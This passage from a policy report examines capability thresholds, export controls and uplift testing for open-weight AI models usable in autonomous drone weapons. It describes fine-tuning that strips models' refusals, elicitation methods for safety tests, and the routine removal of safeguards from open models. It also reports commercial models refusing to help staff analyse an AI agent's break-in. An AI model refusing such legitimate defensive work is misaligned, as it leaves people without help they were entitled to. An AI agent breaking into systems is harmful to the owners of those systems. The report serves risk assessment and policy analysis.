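| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Loss of control |

None of these documents has a category for autonomous weapons, or for conventional weapons generally.

Anthropic's mention of weapons development comes closest to a threshold for autonomous weapons. It applies to AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. A model that helps a dozen engineers fit a detector to a drone falls far below that threshold. Anthropic also said that for now it would test only for AI research, because models are probably strongest there and other fields are harder to assess. It has revised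 the policy several times since. Anthropic (2026) records a clearer threshold for AI research in April and a revised one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the same two thresholds as updated.

OpenAI's entries on autonomy and control address risks other than autonomous weapons. OpenAI uses "long-range autonomy" to mean a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Its loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, but only when people cannot reliably direct or stop the model. A drone that attacks the type of vehicle its operator chose is under control in this sense, so it falls outside the category.

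A company can also restrict weapons work through its terms of use. Anthropic widened its ban on weapons, effective 12 November 2026, to include the software and components that make weapons work and the arming of drones and other autonomous vehicles, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待 Claude AI 模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Verge. Anthropic said it had found several attempts to use its Claude models to develop weapon guidance or control software. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* adds that a qualified human must monitor the autonomous actions of AI agents connected to hardware and stop them if needed. These rules apply to users of a closed service and do not set a capability threshold.

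The gap in the companies' lists also matters to governments. Company frameworks became a foundation for California's and New York's AI laws and for the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the British research institute GovAI. The EU Code and OpenAI's legal framework now list the same four dangers. Signatories of the Code are also supposed to look for other systemic risks, so a company could add autonomous weapons on its own initiative.

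### Possible reasons for the omission

OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their frameworks why autonomous weapons are missing, but OpenAI does publish the five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

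Applying these criteria to autonomous weapons means guessing at OpenAI's reasoning, but two of them, severity and novelty, look like obstacles. A single drone kills few people, so severity would depend on large numbers of drones or a long campaign. Autonomous weapons are also decades old, as the Phalanx and the Harpy show. However, OpenAI allows an outcome to count as new if the scale, the cost or the kind of attacker is new, so a cheap swarm in the hands of an armed group might qualify. The severity threshold is also much lower in the company's legal framework, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A drone attack on a crowd could exceed that, but autonomous weapons are still not on the list.

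The best-documented reason is the difficulty of measurement, which Anthropic gives for limiting its tests to AI research. The frameworks' documented scope is the companies' most advanced models, which excludes small detectors regardless of which dangers the frameworks list.

Other explanations are plausible, but the companies have not given them. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so a developer can refuse to help anyone make them. Many armed forces buy autonomous weapons legally, and some AI companies want those armed forces as customers. A company may also believe that arms control and export law already deal with the problem.

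Adding autonomous weapons to the lists of dangers in developers' frameworks might lead OpenAI or Meta to start testing how well a general model can direct drones, which would be useful. It would not affect a university group publishing a small detector, because the group has no framework to amend.

### The critique by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) is the most direct published attack on the current approach. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. The paper examines the use of foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models, in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. It argues that policymakers have concentrated on the wrong weapons and have therefore chosen controls that do not work.

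They begin by claiming that a focus on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons hides military uses that already put civilians at risk. The danger lists of 2025 and 2026 support what they say about this focus. Their evidence about present uses is weaker, because their main examples are the Israeli targeting systems Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, which they acknowledge are not foundation models. For foundation models they rely largely on proposals and advertising, such as a suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. Later evidence, including the Pentagon's swarm contest, makes their warning look better founded than it did in 2024, although that contest is about commanding drones rather than compiling target lists.

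A single misuse of AI to make biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, even if this has not happened yet. That is a good reason to keep biological weapons at the top of the existing lists, but it does not explain why the lists should leave out other dangers.

Khlaaf and colleagues also claim that compute does not track capability. They cite demonstrations that developers can reproduce a large model's abilities with much less compute, and note that almost no model in 2024 passed the American threshold. They add that small models built for one military task can outperform general ones at that task, and that compute rules do not cover them. Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly answer that an imperfect measure may still be a good first filter, and that more models have crossed 10^26 since. The point about specialised models is harder to answer, because the small detector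 would remain far below the EU threshold under any plausible growth in large models.

Their weakest argument is that restricting the publication of weights is futile because attackers can extract training data and parameters from closed models by querying them, and because adversaries can use commercial models whether those models are open or closed. One of the attacks they cite, by Carlini and colleagues in 2024, recovered only the final layer of some OpenAI models, which is not enough to run them. An attacker can also train a copy on a closed model's answers, but this takes many queries, and the developer may notice and close the account. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a company's service, but it can run a model whose weights are stored on board. A better argument for their conclusion is that restricting new releases leaves all the older models in circulation.

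They conclude from these claims that controls should focus on data, since AI hardware and software are mostly ordinary and a model's distinguishing feature is what it has learned. They want policymakers to consider removing personal information from the training data of commercial models, extending limits on sensitive data to models trained on it, requiring military systems to have a traceable origin, and keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

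Limits on personal data could significantly hinder a system that ranks people as targets, but they would barely affect a drone that looks for armoured vehicles, which needs no personal data. Labelled footage of military vehicles is more relevant to such drones, because it can be used to turn a traffic detector into a weapon component. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest broadening restrictions on sharing and selling data relevant to military AI, and say existing American munitions lists may already cover some of it. Such restrictions would slow an armed group more than an army that films its own battles.

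### Design and end use in export control

Munitions lists classify items partly by purpose, and did so decades before modern AI. The military goods list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 states, includes unmanned aircraft and target-acquisition equipment. It also includes software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment. Members decide for themselves what "specially designed" means, and not all of them interpret it the same way.

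The United States has used a detailed definition since 2013. Broadly, it first covers any item that gained, through its development, the particular properties that make it meet a control, along with any part or software for use in a listed item. Because this would include ordinary screws, the definition then excludes several groups of parts and software. These include software developed for general use, with no particular equipment in mind, and software developed for use with both listed and unlisted equipment. Developers need records from the time of development to show what they intended.

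The general model is clearly not controlled, because its developer did not build it for any particular weapon. That would remain true even if a contractor later put it into a drone swarm. The small detector is not controlled either, because the university group designed it to count traffic. The robot-control model is probably not controlled, since it was made for warehouse robots and delivery drones, but an engineer who adapts it to steer an attack drone may create controlled software.

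The military derivative is different because its makers adapted it to find and rank military vehicles. If they made it for use with listed equipment, such as a military drone, it probably meets the definition. The word "modified" in the Wassenaar list also covers people who started from somebody else's civilian model. Of the three triggers, only purpose places responsibility on whoever adapted the model for military use rather than on the original developer.

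A purpose test is also easy to get around. The makers could publish the same files as a "vehicle recognition model" and leave out any description of the intended use. A model trained on aerial images of lorries for a road survey might find military lorries as well as one an army built to find them, but only the army's model would count as specially designed. A purpose test for models would also differ in principle from the CCW experts' text on whole weapons, which depends on capability rather than design purpose.

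Military end-use controls cover some of what a design test misses. They apply to unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that a buyer in certain countries will use them for military purposes. The EU, for example, can require a licence for an ordinary component bound for a weapons factory in a country under an arms embargo. These controls work when there is a buyer, a destination and a shipment to stop, but a developer who publishes weights usually does not know who is downloading them, where, or for what purpose. American dual-use rules also generally exclude software that anyone can obtain freely, so publishing a model can remove it from the controls that would apply to a private sale.

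The results below apply the EU's compute threshold, the danger lists above and the export-control test of design to the four test cases.

| Test case | Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Named dangers | Specially designed for military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector | No; about three million times too low | No; too small for the frameworks, and no category fits | No; designed to count traffic |
| General model | Either side, depending on its design and the amount of training text | Tested for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but not autonomous weapons | No; designed for general use |
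| Robot-control model | No; about a hundred times too low | No category fits | Probably not, until someone adapts it for a weapon |
| Military derivative | Only if the rule counts the base model's training and the base model is large enough | No category fits, and its makers may have no framework | Probably yes, if the authorities can identify the makers and publication does not exempt it |

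## Thresholds set by measured capability

The small detector falls far below every compute threshold and fits none of the companies' lists of dangers, but a tester could measure within days how well it follows a truck. A threshold could be based on tests like that. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, for any danger. Their framework, produced jointly by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, takes its limits from a companion document on cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. That document also omits autonomous weapons, so a capability threshold for them has to borrow methods from other fields.

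### Performance, uplift and actors

The simplest thing to measure is how well a model does by itself on a proxy task, a harmless exercise that needs the same skill as the dangerous one. Relevant skills include tracking an object in video, navigating without a satellite signal and coordinating several vehicles.

Civilian researchers already run tests close to those a weapons threshold would need, because a drone swarm on a search and rescue mission does much of the same work as one looking for an enemy vehicle. *ESARBench* (2026) is a benchmark for drones in search and rescue. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) simulates a disaster area with three drones, one mapping the ground, one looking for survivors' body heat and one relaying radio messages, and scores the area searched and the share of survivors found. *Say the Mission, Execute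 the Swarm* (2026) compares six language models on covering an area, flying in formation and irrigating land, without human intervention after the mission starts. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), simulated drones given a single written instruction located an incident in 95.7% of 255 missions.

Researchers measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with the model than with the tools they already have, because a high score alone does not show that the model helps more than those tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift" because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

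*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three test conditions. Some participants work with ordinary tools such as search engines, others have the model as well, and the model also attempts the task alone. The last condition shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer. The uplift ratio is participants' performance with the model divided by their performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the highest scrutiny. In a small trial this could happen by chance, since even when none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%.

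Uplift also depends on who receives it. A model that saves a state's engineers a week might let an armed group build something it otherwise could not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Some policies described possible attackers specifically, such as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels like "well-resourced" without explaining them, and some described no attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, had largely published nothing of the kind.

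Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each divided into bands. The taxonomy covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of it also applies to autonomous weapons. The profiles below use simplified versions of Zhang's bands, and the bands assigned to each actor are illustrative.

| Attribute | Novice | Armed group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
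| Skill with AI | Uses existing apps | Builds software around a model | Retrains and redesigns models |
| Knowledge of drones | Little or none | Some specific expertise | Deep expertise |
| Organisation | Up to 4 people | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | More than 100 people |
| Equipment | Consumer goods | Own workshop | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | More than $10 million |
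| Time | Up to a month | One to six months | More than six months |

One of Zhang's scales ranks anyone who can alter a model's weights as an expert. This is reasonable for large language models, but students routinely fine-tune small detectors, so the scale needs changing for autonomous weapons.

Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for ordinary users to download. A test of what novices can do should therefore give them such a version.

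### An illustrative ladder

The levels below illustrate what a threshold based on tests might look like. No government or developer has proposed them. In the table, "whole mission" means searching an unfamiliar area, finding an object of a given category and reaching it, with no radio link to a pilot and no satellite navigation. All results are after full elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do.

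| Level | Observable criterion | Who gains | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scores below a trained human operator on every proxy task | Nobody, or very few | None |
| 1 | Matches a trained operator on at least one proxy task, but is no better than published tools | Nobody new | Developer keeps a record |
| 2 | Beats the best published tool by 10 percentage points on a proxy task, or halves the time professionals need to build a working system | States and companies | Notice to the national authority |
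| 3 | Raises the whole-mission success rate of teams with the armed-group profile by at least half and by at least 10 percentage points | Armed groups | Pre-release review and notice to other states |
| 4 | Untrained people, or the model alone, complete the whole mission with unfamiliar vehicles in at least half of attempts | Individuals | Review, with publication on hold until it ends |

The numbers are debatable, but a rule needs numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting a threshold of "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material.

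Level 3 uses both a ratio and a difference because each can mislead on its own. An increase from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate but adds only one success in a hundred attempts. The highest possible ratio also depends on the starting point. It is 5 if 20% of teams succeed without the model, and 2 if half do.

The ladder ranks models by the weakest actor they enable, which suits a government worried about terrorism. One worried about a rival's army might care most about level 2 and want international notification to start there.

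### How a test would run

Suppose that a developer wants to publish the general model and a national testing body has to place it on the ladder.

1. **Choose harmless proxies.** The testers build a simulated flood in which drones have to find stranded vans, cross five kilometres of farmland without satellite positions, and share out the search again when one drone fails. They score vans found, false alarms, collisions and time. They also check that the scores predict success on similar tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks outside the original data, which is a low bar because it leaves up to three-quarters unexplained.

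2. **Fix the baseline.** The testers list the tools that every participant may use, such as search engines, free autopilot software, published detectors and the best open-weight language models already available. Leaving out the last item would make almost any new language model look powerful.

3. **Set the level.** Before anyone runs the model, the testers write down the criteria, the number of participants and the analysis, and deposit the document with an independent body. A developer who already knew that a model had scored 34% might find good reasons for a threshold of 40%.

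4. **Elicit fully.** A separate team removes the model's refusals, fine-tunes it on relevant data and connects it to drone software. The team has to state its budget, including the computing used each time the model runs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a threshold with no stated compute budget is implicitly permissive at higher compute.

5. **Compare.** Randomly chosen teams attempt the mission with and without the model, which also attempts it alone. The testers then confirm some results outdoors with real drones and parked vans.

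The small detector needs much less testing. Evaluators don't have to recruit participants to learn whether it finds vehicles better than the detectors already available for download.

### Eliciting the most from gpt-oss

The best published example of the elicitation step comes from OpenAI, which tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a technically skilled attacker with good training software, a computing budget of at least $1 million and the ability to collect specialist data. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train the released model much further.

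The team first trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

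The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the team's biology benchmarks, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI calls High. The cyber training had little effect. The model failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI then released it.

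Wallace and colleagues compared the model with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near its level. They had not fine-tuned those competitors, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. The fairly small training dataset and simple surrounding software would have had the opposite effect. A patient attacker could also let the model try many times. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% success on the professional set, which might be feasible against a copy of a system but would be easy to notice against a live one.

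The developer ran these tests on its own product, but the procedure is specific enough for an outside body to repeat. For autonomous weapons, testers could train a general model by rewarding it for completing simulated rescue missions with several drones. The original study would not have revealed the ability to do this, because it involved no vehicles. Fine-tuning the small detector costs so little that a testing body has no reason to test only the published version.

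### Programming a robot dog

The published uplift experiment closest to weapons engineering is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a one-day trial in August 2025 in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave one team its Claude model. Both teams first drove the robot with its ordinary controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write a program to steer it, and finally make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

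The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed incorrect information online, discarded the easiest method and got a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster at some steps, including writing the steering program, although its program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

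Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was tiny and that its staff, who use Claude daily, may have struggled more than most people would without it. Because the members of each team worked together, the experiment effectively compared only two teams, and one talented programmer could account for much of the difference between them. It also tested a closed model. Still, builders of an autonomous drone also have to connect an unfamiliar machine to a camera, a detector and a steering program.

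Before the first trial, staff checked that the Claude model of the time could not do the tasks alone. The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, could do most of them. On four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands, but gave no technical help.

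Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but could not control the push, which needs constant small corrections. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the task successfully, and Ilie and colleagues expect that current Claude models could do it with more time and better supporting software. The model would fall short of level 4 on the illustrative ladder because it did not finish its mission. Still, within a year, an uplift study was partly testing what the model could do alone. A threshold that relied only on human trials would often be out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating uplift for new models from their scores and repeating the human trial only when the estimate comes close to the threshold.

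### How many people a trial needs

In an invented example, 20% of participants complete a drone mission with the baseline tools and 35% complete it with a new model as well. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.75. A trial that could detect this reliably would need many people in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the model has no effect. The figure 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With 20 people in each group, the trial would detect it only about one time in five.

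Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That would take about 224 people per group. If participants worked in teams of four, as an armed group might, even 80% power would require 135 teams per group, or 1,080 people in total. Detecting a large effect, such as an increase from 10% to 50%, takes only about 28 people per group at 95% power.

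Even in the 135-person trial, if 27 people succeed without the model and 47 with it, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 percentage points. The best estimate meets the criterion for level 3, but the bottom of the range does not, so the rule has to specify in advance which one counts. Using the best estimate seems reasonable if meeting the criterion triggers a review, since reviewers can examine the model further, but a ban would need stronger evidence.

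### A biology trial with too few successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift, in which the assumed starting rate turned out to be wrong. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading language models as well as the internet. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

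The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people with the models succeeded (5.2%), against five of 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, which called for about 75 people per group, but the work was much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

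The models may therefore still have had an effect. People with the models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That is good evidence against a fivefold uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence on whether they made success twice as likely.

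A drone trial could fail in the same way. If almost nobody can complete a full mission, the comparison is of little use, so testers should run a pilot study first, score each step as well as the final result, and examine how participants fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies cannot rely on statistical significance alone and must combine numbers with observation. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that reading instructions was a poor substitute for watching somebody do the work.

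### Objections to measured thresholds

A capability test cannot separate civilian skill from military skill, so a strict threshold might delay the best rescue software. Supporters can reply that the threshold only selects models for review, and that comparing each model with published tools lets ordinary software through. Regulators could also consider a model's purpose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter treatment for systems specialised for defence than for general systems of equal ability. Some useful civilian models would still be delayed, which matters more the longer the review takes.

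Changes made after release are harder to test for. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* notes that the evaluation of one model does not transfer to copies modified after release. Elicitation partly addresses this, since testers make the most obvious modifications themselves. They can also test the model in combination with other popular models, for example by connecting a general model to a widely used detector. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change in a model's training, tools or form of release. But testers cannot test a combination with a model that does not exist yet, and if a new model makes an older one dangerous, the older one is already public. Test results should therefore state the budget and the combinations they cover, and the assessment of a later release may have to include what it adds to earlier models.

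Simulation can also give the wrong answer. In biology, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that language models made 57 novices about four times as accurate in exercises without a laboratory, but the physical trial by Hong and colleagues found a much smaller and uncertain benefit. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude trained its software to recognise a green ball, but the software failed when the ball was on green artificial grass. Drone simulations likewise leave out mud, failing batteries and most kinds of jamming. Simulation is still useful for screening, with a few outdoor trials to check how much it overstates capability. It is harder to find out when a test understates capability, because a determined group has months to fix what a one-day trial records as a failure.

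Publishing a test may help malicious actors. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for cyber risks, acknowledges that they could use it to study a model's limits or to practise, although it calls this unlikely. Its developers restrict it to authorised safety research through a licence and warnings, which a determined attacker would ignore. For drones, publishing harmless proxy tasks seems to carry little risk, since rescue benchmarks are already public. The sensitive parts are the elicitation method and the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. A testing body could do the same while publishing the skills tested, the scoring rules, the threshold and some practice examples. Keeping the test scenes secret would also stop developers from training on them.

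### Applying the ladder to the four test cases

The small detector would probably reach level 1. After fine-tuning on aerial images it could follow vehicles well, but so can detectors that anyone can already download. It would reach level 2 only if it were clearly better than those, for example in darkness or when trees partly hide a vehicle. Measuring capability is more useful here than measuring compute, because it lets most student projects through and can still stop an exceptional one. To limit the work, developers could first compare their detectors with published ones on a public set of aerial photographs, and submit only those that score much higher.

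The general model's level depends mainly on the baseline. An open-weight model that matched Opus 4.7 on the robot-dog tasks could plausibly reach level 3 if the comparison group had only the tools of 2024, but might not get past level 1 if the group could use an open model from the previous month. If the baseline moves with every release, many small increases in capability could add up to a large one without any single model reaching a higher level, which is why Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. Level 4 does this because it is based on what people can do with the model, regardless of what else is available. For level 3, a regulator could freeze the baseline for two or three years.

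Testers would have to adapt the robot-control model to a simulated drone, using a fixed number of demonstrations, and have it follow a van through unfamiliar streets. Conventional flight software can already follow things, so the model would start at level 0 or 1 and reach level 2 if it took far less work to adapt than existing software. The model's developer might never think to run such a test. *NS-VLA* (2026), which presents a robot-control model, marks a standard question about safeguards against misuse as not applicable. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) does the same, but adds that its authors would reconsider restricted release if they extended the work to a broader range of robots. Both answers are reasonable for arms that move objects on a table, but they rest on the developers' own judgement rather than on a test.

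The military derivative is the most likely to reach level 3, because its makers have already trained it on labelled military footage that an armed group may lack. A proxy test using civilian vans could miss this advantage, so the testers would also need a private set of military images. The result would not depend on the model's name or stated purpose, which removes the easiest way around the export-control test. Volunteers who publish such a model anonymously would still be unlikely to submit it for testing, so the authorities might not test it until others had downloaded it.

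## Whether open release is the right point at which to intervene

A threshold identifies the models that deserve attention, but it does not show that the time to act is before publication. A government could instead control explosives, drone parts or military footage, or pursue the people who misuse a model. The case for a check before release rests on four claims, which its supporters usually make about cyberattacks and biological weapons:

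1. Some open-weight models add materially to what people can do with autonomous weapons.
2. Publishing the weights removes most of the control that the developer or a government would otherwise have.
3. Testers can detect the addition before publication.
4. Delaying a release, or attaching conditions to it, prevents more harm than it causes.

All four conditions have to be true of the same model. A government has little reason to hold back a model that adds a great deal if a dozen equivalents are already published.

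### What a new release adds

Critics of release controls ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what available models and other technology already make possible. Releasing the small detector adds almost none. Good object detectors have been public for years, so an armed group that could not download the university's traffic counter would use another detector. Conventional software for navigation and dividing up tasks is also widely available.

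A public model can substitute for a withheld one only if it does the same job. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that one model can replace another at finding software flaws but not at breaking into a network unaided. Similarly, an existing detector can replace a new one, but it cannot replace a robot-control model that learns to fly an unfamiliar drone from a few demonstrations. The military derivative may have no public substitute, because it was trained on footage that other groups could not collect. Publishing its weights would give those groups the benefit of that footage.

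Hardware may be scarcer than software, but that alone does not make it the better place to intervene. Commey compares open weights with the cheap drones used in Ukraine, which gave a weaker army an advantage in reconnaissance and precision strikes until both sides had them. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, while drones need factories, supply lines, operators and repairs. A group with no aircraft gains little from a better model. However, hobby shops sell small quadcopters and computers that can run a detector, and banning their sale would affect far more people than reviewing a few unusual models. Military footage and explosives are easier to restrict because they have fewer civilian buyers.

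The claim is therefore plausible for robot-control models and military derivatives but weak for ordinary detectors. No documented case shows an open-weight model enabling a weapon that its builders could not have made without it.

### Major militaries, smaller states and armed groups

The United States and China can train their own models or buy them, so withholding one changes their costs more than their abilities. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says his main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority. He considers it irrelevant whether they publish the weights. According to the summary in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, the most dangerous model might be one that developers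 train in secret and hand directly to military or surveillance agencies. A check at release would not cover such a model.

Smaller states have more to gain from open release. Many cannot afford to train a large model, and a foreign company may refuse to license one to them or may withdraw it during a war. An open-weight model could give such a state a swarm controller years earlier than it could build one. Whether this is harmful depends on how the government uses the controller. It might use it against an invading army or against its own citizens, and no one can determine which by testing the model.

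Armed groups have few substitutes for a released model, but they also have little equipment. A release could make the largest difference to a group that already flies modified commercial drones and has a competent programmer. The argument depends heavily on how many such groups exist, and there is no good public estimate.

### How much control publication gives up

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that governments can still act after weights are public. He wants the American review programme to stop exempting open models. He argues that a ban on those that fail could work because most users get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate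 illegally, but ordinary firms would avoid it. He compares this with gun laws, which governments enforce although some criminals still get guns.

His argument works best for very large models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it. Few groups could assemble that hardware without renting it, so a government would keep some control after publication. But the small detector fits in a file of about 20 megabytes, so anyone can email it, and a drone can run it without a cloud company.

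The two claims examined so far therefore apply most strongly to different models. Publication is hardest to reverse for small models, but these also have the most substitutes. The largest models may add more to what is already available, but they depend on servers that a government can reach. The robot-control model is an exception, because it has few substitutes and runs on a single gaming graphics card. The same is true of a military derivative of a small detector.

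MacCarthy also answers people who call safety reviews of open models pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He says users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs (distillation). The comparison is weak, because the developer of a closed model decides whether to offer fine-tuning and can close an account. It also has little relevance to weapons, because a detector has no refusals to remove. For general models, removing safeguards is routine, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without them, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. A better reason to review open models is that testers can examine what a model does without its safeguards, and a government can act on the result while only the developer has the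 weights.

### What testers can find out in time

Tests can measure much of what a model would contribute to an autonomous weapon, if someone submits it for testing. The number of releases is a problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. That figure excludes detectors and robot-control models. A national testing body could examine perhaps a few dozen models a year in depth, so it would depend on developers to screen their own models first.

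Developers also differ in how much they test. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by trying to make it dangerous, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, as Özcan and colleagues point out. If only one country requires a check, its testers may correctly identify a dangerous skill and hold back a model, but a foreign developer may soon publish a model with the same skill. The check then delays public access to that skill only until the foreign release. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that, on cyber tasks, leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Nobody has measured a similar gap for flying drones.

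### The benefits of openness

The main statement by advocates of open models is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter from the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other companies and groups. The letter argues that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without paying to train them, create competition among suppliers, and free customers from depending on a single provider. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it rejects prohibition as the remedy and warns against "premature restrictions" that would push innovation abroad.

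Google and OpenAI later signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI laboratory that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Both sides have financial interests. Cheaper open models could send more AI revenue to hardware makers, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) notes, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The defence contractor Palantir also signed, and its chief executive has argued that running models in customers' own data centres helps control costs, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*.

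The letter's security argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Its one vivid example is an AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own machines, to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

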